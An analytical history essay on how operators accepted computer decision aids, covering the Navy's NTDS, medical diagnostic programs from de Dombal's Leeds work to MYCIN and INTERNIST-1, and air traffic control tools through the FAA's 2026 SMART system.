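By early 1960 the project's officers had begun to question the separate weapons direction system. It duplicated some of NTDS's work, and passing targets between the two systems took seconds that might matter in battle. Stoutenburgh proposed a merger to the Ships Characteristics Board, which decided what equipment went into new classes of ship. The board approved it in May 1960, on condition that the extra program fit into the existing computers.

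Stoutenburgh used the two frigates chosen for testing NTDS to show what a merger would save.

| | Separate weapons direction | Merged into NTDS |
|---|---|---|
| Consoles | Five | Two, plus a weapons control panel |
| Other equipment | Six refrigerator-sized cabinets and a signal converter | One new signal converter |

The merger would also remove 7,000 pounds of equipment from high in the ship, free 300 cubic feet of space and reduce the number of people needed at battle stations by two.

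It also moved the missile firing key to an NTDS panel. The engagement controller, the crew member in charge of launching, would sit at an NTDS console and use the panel to select missiles, load the launchers and fire. A person still had to press the key, which kept the promise that the computer would never fire by itself.

The merger changed the information behind the decision. When the systems were separate, a crew with its own consoles and target list stood between the computer's recommendation and the launcher. After the merger, NTDS supplied the picture of the battle and recommended the weapon. It also calculated whether the missile could reach the target, ran the safety checks and displayed the recommended time to fire. The fire control radar still had to find the target and lock on to it, which provided some independent evidence. But the engagement controller had fewer ways to notice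 an error in the NTDS picture, and a program failure could now disable weapons direction as well.

The board made this decision about two years before the captains' visit. Boslaugh takes the date from an unsigned 1967 Navy paper, so the month could be wrong, but the Navy had already ordered the new panels in the summer of 1960. He does not say whether anyone told the captains that the firing key was moving. An assurance that the computer would never fire on its own would have given them no reason to expect the move.

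People inside the Navy did object, but they were defending a different kind of authority. The Bureau of Naval Weapons had always controlled weapons direction and resented losing it to the Bureau of Ships, which ran NTDS. Some Bureau of Naval Weapons officers demanded that Joseph Randolph, who was developing the merged system, promise in writing to resign his commission if it failed. Randolph sent the letter but never had to resign.

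The first ship with the merged system was the frigate *Wainwright*, which entered service in January 1966. Her captain, Robert Foreman, had previously run the Navy's Terrier missile project. When the programmers' list of features threatened to leave no room for weapons direction, Foreman studied the program, ranked its functions from essential to unnecessary, and asked the programmers to cut from the bottom. Most captains received a program that others had already written. Foreman's ranking gave him more influence over what the computer would do than any captain could gain by accepting or rejecting its recommendations at sea.

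### The service tests

The Navy tested NTDS at sea from October 1961 to April 1962 aboard the carrier *Oriskany* and the frigates *King* and *Mahan*. The electronics performed much better than critics had predicted. The computers ran for an average of 1,500 hours between failures, against a goal of 200. No equipment failure put a whole ship's system out of action.

The programs were much worse, and failed at least once a day. In *Oriskany*, one wrong instruction in a rarely used part of the program could reset a clock and stop all three computers. This happened several times during simulated mass attacks, when the crew needed the system most. Early in the tests, small errors in the ships' estimates of their own positions made each ship report the same aircraft in a slightly different place, and the system sometimes held three separate tracks for it. Programmers solved the problem with a routine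 that used radar to line up the ships' positions.

Lieutenant Commander Chandler Swallow, who ran the evaluation, concluded that when NTDS worked it was about ten times as fast and accurate as manual plotting. Swallow had worked in the NTDS office, and the admiral in command of the testing organisation had sponsored the project. Boslaugh concedes that this looks like a conflict of interest. But their report recorded the daily failures, and Swallow recommended only provisional approval until programmers had fixed them. Full approval followed in March 1963.

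Senior officers visiting the ships could sit at a console and try the function that matched weapons to threats. Swallow noticed that using it usually made them uneasy, and they spoke of giving up their judgement to a machine. He came to think that the real cause of their unease was the speed of the answer, since a recommendation appeared by the time they had taken a finger off the button. He thought they would have been more comfortable if the computer had seemed to think for a while. He kept reminding them that these were "recommendations not orders", and that they could add information and have the computer try again.

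Swallow described this in a letter more than thirty years later, and his explanation of the officers' discomfort is a guess. The officers may also have seen a practical difficulty. Rangekeeper crews could watch the generated and observed ranges diverge and work out what was wrong, whereas an officer at an NTDS console saw a finished recommendation that combined many aircraft and weapons. The officer could change the inputs and get a new recommendation, but in a real attack might not have time to work out which inputs to change.

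### Use off Vietnam

From 1965 the Navy kept missile ships about 30 miles off North Vietnam to identify and direct aircraft. The area covered some 50,000 square miles and held about 100 aircraft on average and sometimes more than 300. Crews on the first converted cruisers sent there still plotted by hand, and the traffic overwhelmed them. *Chicago*, a cruiser with NTDS, arrived in June 1966, and its crew mastered the job. After that, the Navy assigned the job only to ships with NTDS.

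Even these ships had trouble keeping up, because operators still entered every aircraft by hand. One operator could follow about five aircraft accurately, so a frigate with six operators could handle about 30. In the summer of 1966 some captains asked for equipment that would enter friendly aircraft automatically from their identification signals. *Belknap* received a trial model, and in December 1967 her captain reported that it was "now considered absolutely essential" for the work.

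Four years after the visit to the project office, captains were asking for more automation to handle the tedious task of following friendly aircraft. Their request does not show that they would have let a computer choose targets or fire.

On the night of 19 July 1972, two aircraft flew fast and low towards the frigate *Biddle*. Lieutenant Ralph Muse, the officer evaluating the battle in the combat information centre, called for the captain but judged that there was no time to wait. He also had no time to ask the fleet for permission to fire. Muse ordered two missiles launched, and one aircraft disappeared from the radar. The captain arrived within about thirty seconds. The decision fell to Muse rather than the captain because the attack was so fast and Muse was already in front of the displays, not because the computer had taken it over.

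A battle earlier that year showed how automation could influence a decision to fire even when a person still controlled the firing. The frigate *Sterett* was tracking two small surface craft when her missile radar moved off one of them and locked on to something in the air. The fire control system treated any object rising from a surface target as a missile. The crew also detected a radio signal they attributed to a Soviet-made anti-ship missile, and they quickly fired two missiles at the object, which vanished from the radar. Analysts later concluded that the object was probably not that type of missile, because they believed North Vietnam had none at the time.

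The crew had a second piece of evidence and only seconds to act, so firing may have been the right choice. But the fire control system had already selected a new target and classified it as a threat. Crews of later ships faced similar uncertainty, including the crew of USS *Vincennes*, which carried the newer Aegis system when it shot down an airliner in 1988.

NTDS also let senior commanders see the same picture as the ships under them. Boslaugh reports that these commanders asked fewer questions and tried less often to micromanage, although they could have used the picture to interfere more. They could leave a ship alone while things were going well and intervene if, for example, a fighter flew too close to the Chinese border. This resembles the deliberate restraint that Aghion and Tirole distinguish from rubber-stamping.

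### Why officers came to accept it

Ships received NTDS before most officers wanted it because their superiors ordered it. In 1959 Vice Admiral Herbert Hopwood, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, asked four senior members of his staff whether to offer *Oriskany* for the tests. All four voted against. Hopwood voted in favour and told them they had been outvoted. In September 1960, a year before the sea trials began, Burke ordered NTDS for two of the Navy's most valuable new ships, the carrier *Enterprise* and the cruiser *Long Beach*.

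No one recorded a comparable effect from the promise that NTDS would aid officers' judgement. The Navy was describing the system that way by February 1960, yet Graf found that officers were still reluctant during the tests of 1961 and 1962. Opposition might have been even stronger without the promise, but its separate effect is unknown because no one compared officers who heard it with similar officers who did not.

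Experience with the system probably did more to change attitudes. The captains of all three test ships were confident enough in the equipment to recommend fewer technicians. In 1964, after leading a group of nuclear-powered ships around the world, Rear Admiral Bernard Strean called NTDS the greatest advance in tactical direction since the invention of radar. The fleet had not yet used it off Vietnam, so combat cannot fully explain the change in attitudes. The war added a task that only ships with NTDS could do, and Boslaugh recalls that the fleet then wanted the system to do much more.

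Ships could keep operating during the daily program failures of 1961 and 1962 because they still had other means of following aircraft and directing weapons. By the time *Wainwright* entered service without a separate weapons direction system, programmers had had four years to find and correct faults. If the Navy had started with the merged system, the same failures might have confirmed the fears of the system's opponents.

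Some of the change may also have come from turnover among officers, which could have made the fleet more favourable to NTDS even if few of the original objectors changed their minds. Graf notes that naval officers generally moved to a new post every two or three years, so the captains who asked for more automation in 1966 were probably not the ones who had threatened to leave the computer switched off in 1962. Some of the later captains had come to command through the NTDS and missile programmes, as Foreman had, and younger officers had trained on the system from the start.

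## Computer advisers for physicians, 1970s to 1990s

Physicians could ignore the diagnostic programs that researchers built from the 1970s to the 1990s, whereas the Navy could order its captains to use a computer. The researchers gave much the same assurance as the NTDS office, that the computer would aid the user's judgement. Some also designed their programs to reflect this, for example by having the physician decide first and the computer comment afterwards.

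### Abdominal pain in Leeds

In January 1971 a team led by F. T. de Dombal began testing a diagnostic program on emergency patients with abdominal pain at the General Infirmary at Leeds. The team entered the findings of the registrar, a mid-ranking hospital doctor, into a computer. The program then calculated the probability of each of seven conditions, including appendicitis and "non-specific" pain, which mostly meant pain with no apparent cause.

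The calculation used Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. In its simplest form, the program takes how common a disease *D* is among such patients and multiplies it by how often each of the patient's findings *f* occurs in people with that disease:

P(*D*) × P(*f*₁ | *D*) × P(*f*₂ | *D*) × …

The program divides each disease's result by the total for all the diseases to get its probability. Among the Leeds patients, 28% had appendicitis and 49% had non-specific pain. In an invented example, pain moves to the lower right of the abdomen in 60% of appendicitis cases and 15% of non-specific ones, and the abdominal muscles are tense in 50% and 10%. A patient with both findings scores 0.28 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.084 for appendicitis and 0.49 × 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.007 for non-specific pain. If these were the only two possibilities, the probability of appendicitis would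 be 92%. This multiplication treats the findings as independent, so if they usually occur together, the program counts much the same evidence twice.

Over 11 months the team compared the computer's most probable diagnosis with those of the doctors for 304 patients.

| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| House surgeon, the most junior doctor (266 patients) | 72.2% |
| Registrar | 77.0% |
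| Most senior doctor to see the patient | 79.6% |
| Computer, using the registrar's findings | 91.8% |

The computer outperformed the senior doctors even though they often saw patients hours later, when the signs were clearer. It recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis and wrongly diagnosed it in six patients with non-specific pain, a mistake the senior doctors made 27 times. But de Dombal's team had chosen a problem that suited a computer, since seven conditions covered more than 97% of the patients. The program could not diagnose the other eight patients, some of whom needed urgent surgery for conditions such as a bleeding ovarian cyst.

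The team denied that this was "computer diagnosis" and compared the program to a stethoscope, which doctors use to extend their hearing and are free to disregard. The comparison is accurate in that doctors still chose the treatment, but less accurate about what the program did. A stethoscope transmits a sound for the doctor to interpret, whereas the program interpreted the doctor's own findings and ranked the diseases.

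The doctors did not see the computer's answers while treating these patients, so the trial compared their diagnoses with the computer's but did not test whether the computer helped them. If they had seen the answers and overruled the computer at every disagreement, their accuracy would have stayed at 79.6%.

By the time the trial closed in August 1972, it covered 552 patients and the doctors had improved markedly. The share of inflamed appendixes that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, then rose back towards its old level after the trial ended. Recording every symptom on a form may have made the doctors more careful, and so may knowing that their performance was being measured. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) extended the research well beyond Leeds, comparing periods before and after the program's installation in eight centres,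 with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients.

### MYCIN and its successor

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics, often before the laboratory had identified the microbe. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) gave summaries of ten difficult meningitis cases to MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions judged the resulting prescriptions, along with the treatment each patient had actually received, without knowing that some came from a computer.

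The judges found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford faculty members. The best of the five scored 62.5%, two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN, so the evaluation is better evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists than that it beat them. The judges also disagreed. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN had, while the other four added a second drug and rejected MYCIN's choice. When experts disagree like this, it is hard to say whether a physician who overrides the program has relied on it too little.

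*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, by MYCIN's developers, explains why the program never entered routine use. A consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour, and physicians would have had to find a terminal and retype laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. A physician who knew the crucial fact couldn't enter it until the program prompted for it. Most physicians also seemed satisfied with their own way of choosing antibiotics. Two of the project's infectious disease experts were leaving, money for expanding the program's medical knowledge was hard to find, and the researchers wanted to work on something new.

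MYCIN's developers withheld it because they expected physicians to reject it. Physicians therefore never actually rejected it, and its history cannot show whether they would have felt threatened.

Their next program, ONCOCIN, advised on chemotherapy for patients in experimental treatment plans, and physicians at Stanford's cancer clinic began using it in May 1981. It adopted a form that they already filled in by hand, and using it took five to seven minutes at the terminal. Physicians could enter the data in any order, then accept or change the recommended treatment. In training sessions, the team told physicians that the physician was "the ultimate decision maker" and that the computer would remind them of the plan's details and collect data.

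The first version did not fully live up to this. It prompted physicians to justify even small changes to a dose, such as those that allowed a more convenient pill size. After complaints, the team defined a range for each drug within which physicians could change the dose without giving a reason. The team also made the program repeat the previously prescribed dose if it was within the acceptable range. Physicians already had the right to change a dose, but these revisions made it easier to use.

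### The Teach and Shortliffe survey

In 1980 the Stanford group surveyed 146 physicians about what they wanted from such programs (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981, *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*). Of these, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing. The other 61 came from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated local physicians who did not take the course. About 45% of all respondents were in private practice, and 46% had never used a computer.

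The questionnaire listed eight real or imagined uses of computers, from keeping medical records to standing in for physicians in areas that lacked them. Respondents accepted 5.5 of the eight on average, and more than 80% supported the five main ones. Surgeons accepted an average of 4.4, compared with 6.0 among physicians in fields such as internal medicine and paediatrics. Respondents accepted aids to clinical practice more readily than programs that automated work physicians traditionally did. They also opposed making a computer's advice the standard for acceptable practice.

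Respondents judged seventeen statements about the possible effects of computer advisers. On average, they thought it unlikely that these programs would reduce the need for specialists, harm physicians' self-image or lower patients' opinion of them. They thought it slightly more likely than not that the programs would increase costs and government control, and that patients would blame the computer for mistakes. Teach and Shortliffe conclude that the results do not support the theory that physicians oppose these aids because they fear losing jobs and prestige.

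Respondents disagreed more than the averages show. The statement about self-image averaged 0.32 on a scale from −2 (very likely) to +2 (very unlikely), with a standard deviation of 1.23. Given that average and spread, at least about 12% of respondents must have expected some threat to their self-image, and the real share was probably larger.

Respondents also rated what a program should be able to do, this time with +2 for strong agreement.

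| The program should | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Show that it understands its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Show common sense | 0.75 |
| Imitate physicians' thinking | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make a wrong diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

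Respondents therefore wanted explanations more than perfect advice. Teach and Shortliffe recommend explanations that a physician can understand and finds persuasive, preferably adapted to what that physician already knows. Persuasiveness is a risky goal, though, because an explanation helps a physician reject bad advice only if it exposes the weak step in the reasoning, and a persuasive explanation may hide that step.

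Teach and Shortliffe also write that physicians will clearly reject a program that gives dogmatic advice, however accurate it is. The survey could not establish this, because nobody in it used a program. It also did not describe the same program in two ways. The "aids" and "replacements" on the list performed different tasks, so respondents may have been reacting to the tasks rather than the description. Later experiments have varied the description alone.

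### Oracle, toolkit and critic

INTERNIST-1, a program developed at the University of Pittsburgh from the early 1970s, covered all of internal medicine. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes how it worked. The physician entered the patient's findings from a fixed list of about 3,550. Each finding added 1 to 80 points to a disease's score, depending on how strongly it suggested that disease. The program subtracted up to 30 points for an expected finding that the patient lacked and up to 40 for a finding that the disease could not explain.

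The program then compared the leading disease with others that could account for the same findings. If the leader was at least 90 points ahead, the program accepted it as the diagnosis. Otherwise it asked for more findings, choosing questions that would confirm the leader, eliminate weak rivals or separate close ones. Once it had a diagnosis, it set aside the findings that the diagnosis explained and started again on the rest. It could not withdraw a diagnosis if contradictory evidence appeared later.

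In a test on 19 difficult published cases with 43 major diagnoses, INTERNIST-1 got 25 diagnoses right, the patients' hospital doctors got 28, and the experts who discussed the cases got 35. Miller and colleagues judged the program too unreliable for clinical use.

Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, attributed the poor acceptance of diagnostic programs partly to the ambitious approach of early developers, including themselves. In the "Greek Oracle" model, the physician supplies the findings and waits for an answer. Randolph Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) … Projects*, added that few physicians lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a difficult case. QMR ran on a personal computer and used INTERNIST-1's medical knowledge to answer smaller questions in seconds or minutes.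 It could, for example, list the diseases that fitted a few findings or assess a diagnosis the physician proposed.

Perry Miller, who was not part of the Pittsburgh project, went further with ATTENDING, a program that commented on an anaesthetist's plan for an operation. The paper *ATTENDING* contrasts this approach with that of other programs, which in effect try to tell physicians what to do.

A hypothetical case helps to compare the three. A 58-year-old woman has fever, jaundice and pain under her right ribs, and her physician suspects that a gallstone is blocking the bile duct.

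A physician using INTERNIST-1 entered the patient's symptoms and test results, then answered the program's questions. The program gave a diagnosis an hour or more later. A physician who suspected a gallstone, for example, had no way to enter that theory for the program to consider.

With QMR, the physician can enter only the fever and jaundice and look through a ranked list of diseases, or name the gallstone and ask for a critique. The critique lists the findings that a gallstone would explain, the expected findings that are missing, and others worth checking.

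ATTENDING is used after the surgeons decide to operate. The patient has asthma and has just eaten, and the anaesthetist plans to put a tube in her windpipe to keep food out of her lungs. The program's output might include a warning that the tube could set off an asthma attack, and a discussion of how to balance the two risks.

| Program | Who forms the first judgement | What the physician does next |
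|---|---|---|
| INTERNIST-1 | The program | Accepts or rejects a finished diagnosis |
| QMR | Either, as the physician chooses | Weighs the list or the critique |
| ATTENDING | The physician | Keeps or revises the plan |

The physician has the final say in all three cases, but ATTENDING leaves the physician best prepared to use it. An anaesthetist who has already made a plan can compare the advice against it, and so is what Aghion and Tirole call an informed superior. But this arrangement saves no work, and people may defend a plan simply because it is theirs.

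Perry Miller suggested in *Medical Plan-Analysis* (1983) that critiquing could have social, medical and legal advantages. ATTENDING was then an experimental tool for teaching trainee anaesthetists. Its use in teaching does not show whether experienced anaesthetists would have welcomed its comments or made better plans because of them.

### Why so few physicians used them

If the threat to physicians' authority was the main obstacle to acceptance, programs that left them more of the judgement should have been more popular. QMR and ONCOCIN both left them more, but they were also much faster than their predecessors. A consultation with INTERNIST-1, QMR's predecessor, took 60 to 90 minutes, and only people with an account on a research computer at Stanford could run one directly. Any increase in use could have come from the extra control, the extra speed or both.

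ONCOCIN's users described their complaints in more detail. They disliked interruptions while entering data, and they asked for a printed note of each visit, which made the program more attractive because it saved them from dictating one. They also disliked having to justify small dose changes, which is the only complaint that clearly concerns authority, though it also concerns time. But the project's own staff collected these comments, and physicians may find it easier to criticise a program's interface than to admit to feeling threatened.

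Narrow coverage was a serious problem for INTERNIST-1, which included an estimated 70% to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. For a patient with three major diagnoses, the chance that the program included all three was at best about 42% (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). Miller and colleagues had to reject 23 of the first 42 cases they considered for their test because the program lacked a major diagnosis. A physician with a puzzling patient could not know in advance whether the hour spent using the program would be wasted.

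There is little evidence on liability. Yu and colleagues did not resolve the legal questions about MYCIN, and physicians in the Teach and Shortliffe survey thought, on average, that serious legal and ethical problems were slightly unlikely. Neither study followed physicians who had to decide whether to act on a program's advice and take responsibility for the result.

Authority seems to influence which tasks physicians will give up. Teach and Shortliffe suspected that physicians had resisted automated history-taking systems, despite their accuracy, because the systems threatened a traditional part of the job. In *Many roads lead to Rome*, a much later interview study, physicians were willing to hand over many tasks but did not want certain others automated, even by an accurate and easy-to-use system, and generally gave no reason.

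The practical obstacles alone, though, were enough to prevent routine use of MYCIN and INTERNIST-1. Even a physician with no fear of computers would have had little reason to spend an hour typing. Randolph Miller (1994), in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, also warned against treating the whole field as a failure. No one diagnostic program was widely used, but diagnostic systems as a group, many of them simple, had become common.

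### Attitudes and use

Teach and Shortliffe's survey could identify features that physicians disliked before anyone spent years building them. It was less reliable for predicting whether physicians would use a system, because nearly half of the respondents had never used a computer. The respondents were also unusual physicians, since more than half had signed up for a course on the subject and only 41% of the comparison sample replied.

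Half of the physicians who took the course answered the questionnaire again afterwards. They reported understanding many more computing concepts. The course had also raised their demands on the programs, but it had barely changed their acceptance of them.

Experience and attitude are also difficult to separate. *Consultant Attitudes on the Impact of Computers*, a postal survey answered by 471 of 846 British hospital consultants, found more negative attitudes among those who did not use computers. Non-users may have avoided computers because they had doubts, or users may have lost similar doubts through experience.

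Physicians can also approve of a system and still struggle to use it. In *Exposure to and experiences with a computerized decision support intervention*, a later survey of 112 general practitioners, 80% called decision support a useful source of advice and 60% found it difficult to fit into daily practice, so at least 40% held both views. Only 13% reported a general resistance to such systems. To learn how these doctors used the system, a researcher would have to count the patients for whom they could have consulted it, the times they did so, and the times the advice changed their decision.

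## Air traffic control, from conflict alerts to the SMART tool of 2026

American air traffic control has two groups of operators, and a computer that helps one group can change the work of the other. Controllers keep aircraft apart, and each is responsible for a block of airspace called a sector. At cruising altitude, any two aircraft must stay at least five nautical miles apart unless they are far enough apart vertically. Traffic managers delay or reroute flights, often hours ahead, so that no sector or airport receives more aircraft than it can handle.

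The FAA introduced decision support tools for air traffic controllers in the 1990s, after long trials in which controllers helped shape them. In 2026 it introduced an AI system called SMART, but this time the controllers' union said it had not been involved. Officials presented the tools as aids both times.

### Predicting conflicts 20 minutes ahead

Since the 1970s, a program called conflict alert has warned controllers when two aircraft are about to come too close. It projects their recent movement forward by about two minutes. Two jets flying towards each other at 480 knots each would close a gap of 32 nautical miles in that time, so the controller can do little except turn one of them at once. Pilots have a separate cockpit warning system, whose instructions contradicted a controller's before the 2002 collision over Überlingen.

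The User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) predicted conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the FAA, developed it from an older, more ambitious programme whose final stage would have had computers separate aircraft automatically. URET kept the conflict prediction but not the automatic control.

The program took each aircraft's planned route, radar position and typical performance, added the forecast winds, and calculated where the aircraft would be at each moment. It then looked for pairs that would pass too close. Suppose two jets are at the same height, one flying east and one north, and each covers eight nautical miles a minute. If they are *a* and *b* miles from the point where their routes cross, the closest they will come to each other is

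|*a* − *b*| / √2.

With *a* = 120 and *b* = 112, they pass 5.7 miles apart, which is legal. But if the eastbound jet has 17 knots more tailwind than forecast, it reaches the crossing half a minute early and the two pass only 2.8 miles apart. A tool that predicts this far ahead must either warn about many pairs that would have passed safely or miss some that would not. A controller who has a quarter of an hour to act can also wait to see whether the warning persists.

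URET is named for its other function, evaluating pilots' requests. When a pilot asked for a more direct route, a controller could enter it as a trial plan and see whether it would cause a conflict, including in the next sectors. Before URET, the controller had to work this out from the radar screen and paper strips, and could not easily check beyond the sector. The program did not recommend ways to resolve conflicts and could not send instructions to pilots. It ran at the desk of the associate controller, who plans ahead while a colleague talks to the pilots.

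Controllers at the Indianapolis en route centre, which handles aircraft between airports, began using a prototype of the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) on live traffic in 1996, and those at Memphis followed in 1997. MITRE revised the program as they used it, and union representatives took part. By 2006 the FAA had installed URET in all 20 centres in the contiguous United States, and it later built the same functions into the centres' main computer system.

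Apart from its conflict detection, URET may have appealed to controllers because it replaced many of the paper strips with an electronic list, which saved them a good deal of writing and sorting. The physicians who liked ONCOCIN's printed notes had also welcomed the reduction in paperwork.

### Scheduling arrivals

NASA's tools dealt with aircraft on their way to a busy airport. The Traffic Management Advisor estimated when each would arrive if nobody delayed it, then worked out a schedule the runways could handle. In its simplest form, if *E*ᵢ is the estimated arrival time of aircraft *i* and *s* is the shortest interval between landings, the scheduled time is

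*S*ᵢ = max(*E*ᵢ, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *s*).

If an airport can land one aircraft every two minutes and three are due at 12:00, 12:01 and 12:02, they get slots at 12:00, 12:02 and 12:04, so the third must arrive two minutes late.

The traffic manager entered the airport's landing rate and could change the landing order. Controllers saw how long each aircraft had to be delayed and decided whether to slow it down or give it a longer route. So the advisor was decision support for the manager, but its output was closer to a target for controllers, because they had very little say in whether to delay an aircraft.

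The passive Final Approach Spacing Tool was for the controllers nearest the airport. It labelled each aircraft on the radar screen with a runway and a place in the landing order, which the controller could change. NASA also planned an active version that would recommend turns and speeds. In the mid-1990s, Katharine Lee and Thomas Davis of NASA described the project as a cooperative design by controllers and engineers. Controllers tried successive versions in simulation, and the engineers rewrote the program's sequencing rules to fit how controllers worked. In 1996, controllers at Dallas/Fort Worth used the passive version on live arrivals, and NASA reported higher landing rates in busy periods.

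### Participation as a rival explanation

If controllers accepted these tools, it may have been because the FAA and NASA called them aids, or because controllers had helped to make them. Field trials turn up faults that engineers would not think to look for. For instance, a later tool for New York's traffic managers shows in red, yellow or green whether a thunderstorm will block a departure route, and its developers spent years adjusting details such as how fast the colours could change.

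The Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS) is another useful comparison from the 1990s, though it mainly provided new radar displays and gave little advice. The FAA ordered it in 1996, largely as a finished product. In 1997 controllers objected that, among other things, its windows could hide the traffic behind them, and the FAA had to pay for a redesign.

| System | Controllers' part in the design | What happened |
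|---|---|---|
| URET | Field trials from 1996 | Used in every centre in the contiguous states |
| Traffic Management Advisor | Field trials in the 1990s | Used nationally, later under a new name |
| Passive Final Approach Spacing Tool | Years of simulations, then a live trial | Never spread nationally and fell out of use |
| STARS | Little until after the purchase | Used nationally after a redesign |

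STARS shows that controllers can reject equipment that does not threaten to make decisions for them. Reassuring them about their judgement would not have helped, because they wanted to see the aircraft. By contrast, controllers had shaped the spacing tool as thoroughly as anything on the list, but the FAA still dropped it. Their participation may have made the tool acceptable in Dallas, but it did not make it easy to adapt to other airports, where runways and working habits differed.

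Four systems are too few to settle the question, especially since participation has other effects. Controllers who help design a program learn how it works, and they may also defend it because it is partly theirs. Unlike the FAA's purchasing history, experiments on whether controllers accept advice can hold these factors constant.

### What SMART recommends, and to whom

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to predict where there will be too many flights, and recommends changes to routes and departure times. In its summary sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the FAA calls it a "planning layer" and states that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. In OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's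 airspace* (2026), FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford argues for SMART on the grounds that no FAA facility has a single picture of the whole national airspace.

The Air Current, an aviation news service, described SMART's beginnings as a "stealthy" programme that Bedford led personally, with three companies competing for it. On 22 June 2026 the FAA announced that Air Space Intelligence had won the contract, which is worth $875 million over 12 years. According to the FAA's *Duffy Selects Air Space Intelligence* (2026), the contract also covers the new data system for the Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, which manages traffic flow for the whole country. SMART went into use 13 weeks after the announcement.

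A recommendation passes through several hands, which Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, sets out.

| Who | What they do |
|---|---|
| FAA specialists at the SMART centre in Washington | Review the data and send recommendations on |
| The Command Center in Warrenton | Passes them to the facilities concerned |
| Managers at each facility | Decide whether to act on them |
| Controllers | Keep the aircraft separated, whatever the managers decide |

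The right to refuse therefore belongs to local managers, although officials have sometimes described it as belonging to controllers. Willis (2026), in *Panic as Trump admin rolls out ‘actually insane’ flight tool*, relays a *New York Times* report in which officials described recommendations that controllers could "choose to heed or ignore". According to Travel Tomorrow, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy also spoke in April of a controller receiving the notice up to two hours ahead. Officials may have been using "controller" to mean anyone who works in air traffic control. But if a manager accepts a reroute that moves ten flights from one sector into another, the controller in the second sector must separate ten more aircraft without having been given a recommendation to accept or refuse.

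Local managers may also find it awkward to refuse a recommendation, because it comes from Washington through the Command Center, which normally approves national traffic restrictions. A manager who refuses is disagreeing with colleagues at two higher offices as well as with a program's output, and probably knows less about traffic nationally than those colleagues do.

### From the assurance to all 22 centres

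On 15 September 2026 Duffy told a dinner of the National Artificial Intelligence Association that AI would enter the airspace in "a slow roll". Ryan (2026), in *Duffy*, quotes the secretary as describing it as "AI that will provide information to them", meaning the controllers. The article's headline writer, not Duffy, described AI as assisting controllers and not replacing them. Duffy's own promise was about function, with AI providing information and people making the decisions.

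Days before the launch, airlines still could not find out whether they were allowed to opt out, according to a Politico report that Raw Story summarises in *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool* (2026).

The trial began on 21 September with flights at Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington, the three main Washington-area airports. On 10 November the FAA announced that 180 flights had taken new routes with SMART's help. It put the average saving at 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight. It also said it was extending the system to the airspace of all 22 en route centres. Willis had given 2028 as the date for national use.

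On the day SMART launched, Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district is close to Reagan National, called for its suspension. On 9 October, more than two dozen lawmakers asked for a pause. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), said that they had seen no safety evaluation and knew of no effort to train staff. Several sources had told them that frontline safety workers heard about SMART "mere days in advance or not at all". Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*, reports that they also asked how the system would perform in severe weather or an equipment failure, and who would be responsible if a recommendation contributed to an accident.

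According to press coverage, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association made the broader complaint that the FAA had not consulted it on the design, testing or implementation of SMART. The union represents traffic management coordinators as well as controllers, as its president told Congress (Daniels, 2025, *Written Testimony of Nick Daniels*), so it could have spoken for both the people who receive the recommendations and the people who handle the resulting traffic.

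The government's answer has been mostly about authority. The Transportation Department replied that SMART gives recommendations to FAA staff, who decide whether to use them, and that the tool neither controls aircraft nor replaces controllers. This reply does not cover what the FAA tested or whom it trained, and the November announcement did not address either point, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*.

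The lawmakers had also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standard SMART would have to meet before wider use. Ninety days from the launch is 20 December, but the FAA announced the national extension on day 50.

Three days after the announcement, a ground stop began that disrupted air travel for days. Officials said it was unrelated to SMART (Associated Press, *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*, 2026). On 24 November, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reported that House Democrats were again asking for details of testing, training and oversight.

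### What 180 flights can show

The trial figures show that the system ran and that managers acted on some of its recommendations. The figures cover an average of 3.6 flights a day, at airports that together handle roughly 2,000 take-offs and landings, and a total of 30 hours saved over seven weeks.

Whether SMART really saved those hours depends on how long the rerouted flights would have taken on their original routes, which can only be estimated. Choosing the flights with the largest predicted savings can then produce an apparent saving even when there is none. For example, a program might consider 20 reroutes that make no real difference, with the predicted saving 10 minutes too high for half of them and 10 minutes too low for the other half. If it recommends only the ten that seem to save time, the average predicted saving is 10 minutes, but the true saving is zero. SMART's forecasts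 are presumably much better than that, but the FAA's announcement doesn't include enough information to tell how much better.

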